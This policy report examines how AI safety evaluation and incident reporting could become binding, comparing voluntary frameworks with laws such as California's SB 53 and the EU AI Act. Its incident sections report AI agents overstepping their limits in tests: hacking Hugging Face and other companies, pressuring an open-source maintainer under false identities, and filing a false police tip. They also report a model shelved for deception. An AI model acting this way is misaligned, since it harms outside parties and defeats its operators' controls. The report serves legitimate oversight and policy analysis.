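# Regional and sectoral AI oversight: making safety evaluation and incident reporting binding

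## What are regional and sectoral AI oversight?

In regional AI oversight, a group of neighbouring countries or a state within a federation makes and enforces rules for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. In sectoral oversight, the regulator of a single industry makes and enforces the rules. Sectoral oversight is older, and aviation authorities and medicines agencies already regulate their industries' products, which increasingly contain AI.

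In most places, the companies that build the most advanced AI still decide for themselves how to test it and what to disclose when it fails. A practice becomes binding when the law requires it and an authority can enforce it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, but the vast majority are not binding, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

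### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind a leading chatbot qualifies because it can do tasks as different as debugging software and explaining a tenancy agreement. Even an excellent email spam filter does not, because it does only one task. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken both. Lawmakers need a firmer test than "most capable", so they usually set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The World Internet Conference defined frontier AI by capability alone, which will not go out of date as quickly as a fixed threshold but gives companies no number to check their models against.

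A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It sets out in advance what should trigger a response and what that response will be. For example, a framework might commit the developer to extra safeguards once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

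An evaluation is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. As with a car crash test, the purpose is to find failures before they hurt anyone. For example, a tester might build a mock company network and see whether the model can break into it.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, though statutes differ on how they separate the two. *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, which is an incident. If the pedestrian had jumped out of the way, it would have been a near miss.

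Near misses with frontier models have already happened. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, set a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

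That episode is a near miss under a harm-based definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a different definition that three US agencies have since proposed. Under their proposal, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. This definition doesn't require harm, so the British case would probably count as a full incident.

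The label matters in practice because near misses far outnumber harms in industries that count them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. If they are, a scheme that collects only reports of harm would miss most of the available warnings.

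### Testing and reporting

Oversight of frontier AI has two parts, safety testing and incident reporting. Testing is meant to find problems in a model before its release and, ideally, again while people are using it. Reporting collects information about what goes wrong despite the testing.

Testing alone leaves a gap, because testers mostly look for failures they have already thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point to behaviour that emerges only in use, new kinds of attack and unforeseen uses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many risks depend so heavily on context that they may appear only after release. They propose borrowing from health care's adverse-event systems, through which doctors and manufacturers report bad reactions to drugs that have already passed their trials.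 Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that sufficiently complex systems will eventually have severe accidents.

Unlike testing before release, incident reporting usually begins only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. That may be tolerable for a shop's faulty chatbot, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and the case for testing before release rests mostly on harms of that kind. The two functions also inform each other, since a report of an unexpected failure gives testers something new to look for.

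### Regions, sectors, nations and treaties

A regional arrangement covers a group of neighbouring countries, or one state or province within a federation. The EU and California, for example, can both pass laws that outside companies must obey to serve customers there. A sectoral arrangement covers an industry rather than a territory. Wei and Heim mention the US road-safety regulator's incident-reporting rule for autonomous vehicles, which applies to a company that runs self-driving taxis but not to one whose chatbot gives a patient bad advice.

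A national law, by contrast, can cover every industry, but only within one country's jurisdiction. A worldwide treaty binds the states that ratify it, which must then impose rules on their own companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, but warns that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

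Regional oversight can extend beyond its region. The Council of Europe, a regional human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join it. To reach agreement, the negotiators included exemptions for the private sector and for national security, which GPPi expects to weaken the treaty. Regional rules can also spread without a treaty. Lawyers call it a "Brussels effect" or a "California effect" when one jurisdiction's rules shape conduct elsewhere, often because a company finds it cheaper to run one version of a product than two. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this spillover as a governance strategy in its own right.

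### The steps from voluntary to binding

Seven steps lead from a company's free choice to a government veto.

1. A company promise. The developer publishes a safety framework and can rewrite it at will. Such frameworks are the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there are no standardised outside audits to check them.
2. A joint pledge. Several companies promise the same thing together. On 29 September 2026 six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the US government's new term for AI. They agreed to internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories have no common auditor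 and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes clear. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
3. A published standard. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. Nobody has to follow them, but an outsider can now compare a company's conduct with a text the company did not write.
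4. A duty to disclose. The law makes the developer publish certain information. One Californian statute requires summaries of training data, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports.
5. A duty to report. The developer must tell an authority about certain events by a deadline. Under California's SB 53 it has 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
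6. A duty to be tested. The developer must let outsiders examine its model or its safety measures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require review by independent verification organisations.
7. A power to stop a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three US bills that would create this power, none of them yet law. Under one, the MONITOR Act, no advanced model could go out without approval.

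Legislators need not take these steps in order, and one statute can combine several. The legal label also does not determine how much choice a company has. A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains. Yet Hashim and colleagues think a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Such informal pressure may well work, but the benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified, and a later president could end the arrangement unilaterally.

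In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, which advocate binding rules, objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". OpenAI has itself called for compulsory testing before release. Its support is some evidence that large developers could accept such a requirement, but weak evidence that the requirement is well designed, because mandatory reviews would also favour rich companies over cheaper rivals, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

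### What any scheme has to settle

Lawmakers must first decide who is covered. They could set a threshold based on compute or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and they advise lawmakers to leave room to replace the metric as well as change the cutoff. Lawmakers must also decide whether duties fall only on the developer or also on the hospital or bank that uses the model and may see a failure first.

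A rule also needs a trigger, the event that sets off a duty. If the trigger is too broad, the authority gets more reports than it can handle, and if it is too narrow, companies can avoid reporting. Wei and Heim recount how some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The EU's reporting duty for frontier models also depends on one definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

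Reports may go to a regulator with the power to punish or to a neutral body without it. US aviation has both, and its best-known voluntary scheme sends reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim suggest that severe incidents could have two deadlines, one for a short notice soon after discovery and a later one for explaining the causes. Someone must also decide who else sees the report, because other developers could learn from an account of a safety hazard, but details of an unpatched security flaw could help an attacker.

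An authority that receives a report might file it, investigate, order changes or impose a fine, and its response affects all the earlier choices. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries and found that reporting systems rarely work for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine tend to keep quiet. Compulsory testing needs the same decisions. Somebody must choose the tester, set the date, decide who can see the results and say what happens when a model fails.

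### The case for starting with a region or a sector

The simplest argument for regional oversight is speed. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, while Congress has yet to pass any of its bills. Part of the delay is procedural. Saxena reports that one 269-page federal draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write it, called the process "frustratingly slow". Smaller groups of countries also move faster than global bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review attributes the pace of clubs such as the G7 partly to their members already broadly agreeing.

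The second attraction is that existing regulators already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their industry. Bommasani and colleagues think these regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover without new AI-specific authority. IAPP's *No new acronyms required* traces the preference for existing regulators to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who warned against creating a separate body of law for each new technology.

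Acting locally also produces evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the US states as laboratories for different approaches. For countries with little say in global rule-making, local action may be the only realistic course. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who identify national and regional strategies as the most tractable way to counter that exclusion.

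### The case against

A system of separate regulators is poorly suited to general-purpose models. The same fault might cause a wrong dose in a clinic and a bad lending decision in a bank, and each regulator would record only an isolated error. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that a forum of four UK regulators has warned that AI agents are outpacing existing oversight, and that firms told the forum they want more coordination between regulators.

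The opposite failure is duplication, which is a serious problem in US cybersecurity. Wei and Heim count at least 45 incident-reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them overlapping. Having many separate schemes adds paperwork and can also make the data less useful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that relying on state or single-industry schemes will probably yield data too uneven to combine.

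Another worry is that firms will move to wherever the rules are laxest. A developer can train a model in one place and sell access to it almost anywhere, so a strict state might drive the developer out and still face the risks of its models. How serious this problem is depends on who the rule covers. If it covers anyone who offers a model to Californians, a developer that moves its office to Texas must still comply unless it gives up its Californian customers. A small country has much less leverage because its market is easier to give up. A rule about sales also does not cover a model that the developer uses only in-house.

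These objections are strongest where a failure can spread. Wei and Heim's review suggests that local and industry systems are better placed to handle incidents of limited scope, while national and international ones concentrate on severe events or those with lessons for a whole industry. CSET's answer is to have one central authority set minimum requirements that each agency can adapt. Its follow-up, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), lists what every report should contain, including the type of event, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. CSET argues that if all reports shared these elements, medical and transport regulators could run separate schemes and still produce comparable records.

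## How far do voluntary safety frameworks work?

Voluntary frameworks have led the largest AI developers to publish far more about how they handle severe risks, but have been much less effective at holding a developer to a decision it wants to reverse.

### What companies have promised

Many of today's frameworks go back to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More companies joined over the following months, bringing the total to twenty, according to the British government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

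Each company that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies chose their own thresholds and could change their approach as long as they published their reasons, and the text does not provide for an inspector or penalties.

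Some signatories did not keep even their promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty without one, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts six. The counts probably differ because IBM and Samsung published documents that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes only as similar to frameworks.

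The G7's Hiroshima process produced a separate code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The code contains 11 commitments, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have not signed it the way they sign national pledges. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code. Shared questions make companies easier to compare than frameworks that each firm organizes differently, but the answers are still self-reported.

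Some safety information is too sensitive to publish, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs a private channel for sharing it. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out the terms. Six firms take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share weaknesses in models (such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. A firm that learns of a dangerous capability in a rival's model may therefore test its own models for it, but may not use the information to build a better product.

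The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, though it doesn't name any. Governments are not yet part of the arrangement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a wider scheme that included near misses. Developers would report to government as well as to each other, and only those that contributed information would receive any. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reporting does, but under its present arrangement a report of a near miss would go to five competitors but not to any public authority.

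### What the scoring studies found

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

Those numbers look dreadful, but the yardstick is deliberately ambitious, and these industries had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already agreed to. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which covers matters such as internal audit and board oversight. Here the methods already exist in banking and aviation, so AI companies would mostly need to adopt them. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati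 company that came third.)

The study scores documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document says. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

Wang and colleagues tried to score the conduct of the 16 companies that had signed an earlier set of commitments to the White House. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76% of their initial scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

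The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average could be at most about 21%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with government.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

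| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of published framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, which is some evidence that the studies are measuring something real. The scores themselves are not comparable, because the White House commitments were much less demanding. Wang and colleagues also scored some items generously. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no such products. But a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it scored zero.

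Neither study can show that a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without any pledge to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to meet it. That would help, although companies would still be assessing their own compliance.

An outside reviewer could check compliance directly, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading a framework's commitments as written leaves a lot open to interpretation. One alternative is to translate each commitment into specific controls, as auditors do in finance. A promise of "appropriate review before release" might become a rule that two named officers must sign a form. A reviewer can check for the signatures but can't tell from them whether the decision was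 sensible. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 promised roughly annual outside reviews, limited to questions of procedure.

### A shelved model and a disputed threshold

The best recent evidence that voluntary standards can constrain a company comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

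OpenAI made a real sacrifice that no law required. But it is hard to know how much the written framework influenced that decision. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", so the same people could have released the model after seeing the same results.

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the wording that took effect in July 2026, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, explains that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring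 its own AI development closely by that point. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe it had crossed the threshold.

METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its best guess was that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown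 calls, research group says*.

Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

An outside assessor with good access challenged Anthropic's public account within three months, without a regulator's involvement. But Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning anyone else could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, though METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown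 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

That worry is reasonable, and a regulator would face it too, but a regulator could read the redacted pages without the company's permission. An October review had even stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not veto publication or redact anything, but a less confident company might have.

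### The case for keeping frameworks voluntary

Defenders of voluntary rules can point out that safety tests quickly become outdated. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026, meaning its models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a worrying model from a less worrying one. If a legislature had named those tests in a statute in 2025, companies would now be legally required to run them despite learning very little from the results.

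A voluntary framework left Anthropic free to try another approach, and it built an index that grades how much of its research AI performs, from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude was leading 26% of the measured work by August, up from under 1% in February. Few legislatures could have designed such a measure as quickly, and they would have lacked the internal data. However, there is no standard method for such an index, and AI systems may end up grading AI-generated work.

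A second argument for voluntary frameworks is that people tend to keep quiet when they expect a fine. Anthropic's August report disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

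Both arguments are good reasons for flexible tests and for protecting candid reports, but not for leaving the company free to withdraw its promise.

### What a company can rewrite

Google DeepMind's framework once defined one danger level as AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version compares it only with "historical rates". An outsider could in principle have checked whether AI research had reached the old level, but would struggle to do so with the new one. The new version also lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

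Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although both companies had promised at Seoul to give reasons. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, it did explain why at length. People can use that explanation to judge the decision, but the commitment is gone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may well be improvements, but the same company sets the threshold, revises it and decides whether it has crossed it.

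Competition makes developers more tempted to rewrite their safety frameworks. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks, and a company that delays a model to meet its own standards may lose customers to one that has none. Some frameworks explicitly take competitors into account. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, the others have grounds to relax theirs.

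The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their rivals press ahead. This is true when a company imposes a threshold only on itself, but much less so when the threshold applies to every company selling in the same market. The Forum's point is therefore a fairly good argument for a common rule.

### Which parts can become law

The duty to publish a framework could go into law almost unchanged. Anyone can check whether the document exists, but signatories to the Seoul commitments faced no penalty for failing to publish one. The promise to explain changes to a framework would be nearly as easy to enforce if the law also required a public record of each version.

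A law can also require every developer to state its thresholds in advance and say what it will do at each one. The Seoul text already says that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. A law would need to require this, because a phrase like "historical rates" does not meet that standard. It would also need to give someone access to the evidence. In Anthropic's case, the reviewers agreed with the company about the level of risk but doubted its account of the threshold, which they could do only because they had seen its internal data.

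Making notification a legal duty would take a little drafting. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised to tell a US government body when a model required stronger protection than the company's standard level. Most other frameworks say less about notification, or state only that the company "may" share information. Lawmakers would have to name the recipient and set a deadline, but notifying is simple and easy to verify.

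A statute cannot simply copy companies' judgements of acceptable risk, because the companies have not defined them clearly enough. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and they rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". If a statute repeats those words and leaves their meaning to developers, developers will still decide how much risk is acceptable. A public authority could decide instead, but it would need its own expertise and the power to make that decision, which no voluntary framework provides.

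Lawmakers have so far mostly built on the companies' own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum for what their frameworks must contain.

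## Which AI incidents must be reported, and which go unreported?

Reporting laws cover only the events they define as incidents. The main definitions now in law depend on serious harm, such as death, injury or very large losses. During 2026, AI agents being tested repeatedly entered other organisations' computer systems, apparently without injuring anyone, and much of what happened therefore fell outside the reporting laws.

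### Who noticed, and when outsiders found out

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected and contained an intruder in part of its systems, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026). It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. The models had been taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model used only in-house. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

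In late July, Fortune (2026) confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed the systems of Modal Labs, another technology company, as well as those of Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved. METR published its investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's fuller account. By then, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach.

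OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began reading test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations, according to PBS. The earliest incident dated from April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic disclosed the incidents a week after the review began.

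Anthropic then widened its search to less serious cases and found the false tip to police. On 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, inventing a sighting of someone near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

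Anthropic's models had also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. All 20 were incomplete and the department processed none of them, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A State Department official dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. The official's dates seem more reliable. By those dates, more than 13 months passed between the first applications and 8 October 2026, when Anthropic told the government.

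OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after a breach involving the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health benefits, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May that involved its Gemini model. The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The executive thinks the true number is probably above 80, though his company sells protection against such actions.

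In the Philadelphia case, the police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. Had California's 15-day deadline applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, and the police would not have learned of the tip any sooner. With a shorter deadline, they could have learned of it at most nine days sooner. To find the tip earlier, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests more closely.

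OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the July intrusions before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In the United States, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to the October disclosures by declaring that it was "not optional" for companies to notify those affected and repair any harm. As PJ Media points out, it named no penalty for a company that stays silent. Seven weeks later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

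### Six definitions

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table compares the Western legal definitions with the OECD's, which is meant to give governments a common vocabulary, and with the two that US agencies published in October 2026. In the agencies' terms, "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

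| Term | What it covers | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | One or more AI systems lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes, though a separate term, "AI hazard", covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49): serious incident | An AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though a breach of rights is enough without physical damage |
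| California, SB 53: critical safety incident | Four kinds of event, listed below | Yes for three kinds, no for one |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended: critical safety incident | Closely follows California's list | As in California |
| US agencies: SI control incident | Agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures | No |
| US agencies: SI control near-miss | An event falls short of a control incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one | No |

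California's law lists these four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
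3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been hurt, and it is hard to satisfy. California and New York both considered a broader trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed used nearly the same wording, but later amendments replaced it with California's narrower list.

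The EU's list is broader but vaguer. The Act leaves many of the list's terms undefined or only loosely defined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting process, according to DLA Piper (2025). For example, the Act does not specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious".

### Three episodes against the definitions

The next table applies the definitions to three of the 2026 episodes. Most of the entries are interpretations of the texts, but the California entry for the Hugging Face intrusion is the state's official position.

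| | Hugging Face intrusion | False tip to Philadelphia police | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Probably yes: the agents compromised another company's systems, which is a harm to property | No: a spam filter stopped the tip. It may be a hazard, because a false tip could mislead detectives | No: the department processed none of them. The case for a hazard is weak |
| EU serious incident | Unclear: it depends on whether the damage was serious harm to property or breached fundamental-rights law | No: it caused none of the listed harms | No: they caused none of the listed harms |
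| California and New York critical safety incident | No: nobody died or suffered injury, and the deception clause fits poorly | No: nobody suffered injury, and the model was not deceiving Anthropic | No: nobody suffered injury, and there is no sign of deception aimed at Anthropic |
| US control incident | Yes: the agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them, and nobody had instructed them to | Unclear: Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms | Unclear: it depends on whether the tests confined the model to practice forms |

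The false tip is hard to classify. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. They did not rule out filling in and sending forms, so on a strict reading the model broke no rule. However, the US agencies' definition also covers "implicit" limits, and their examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outsiders, as National Law Review notes. Few people would think that permission to practise on web pages implied permission to send false evidence to the police. But if implicit limits count, the operator decides after the event what they were, and an operator that would rather not report has some room to interpret them narrowly.

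### Why California said no

California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That conclusion is understandable given the law's wording. No theft of model weights caused an injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models for a time, but such a loss must be reported only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The break-in at two technology companies also fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

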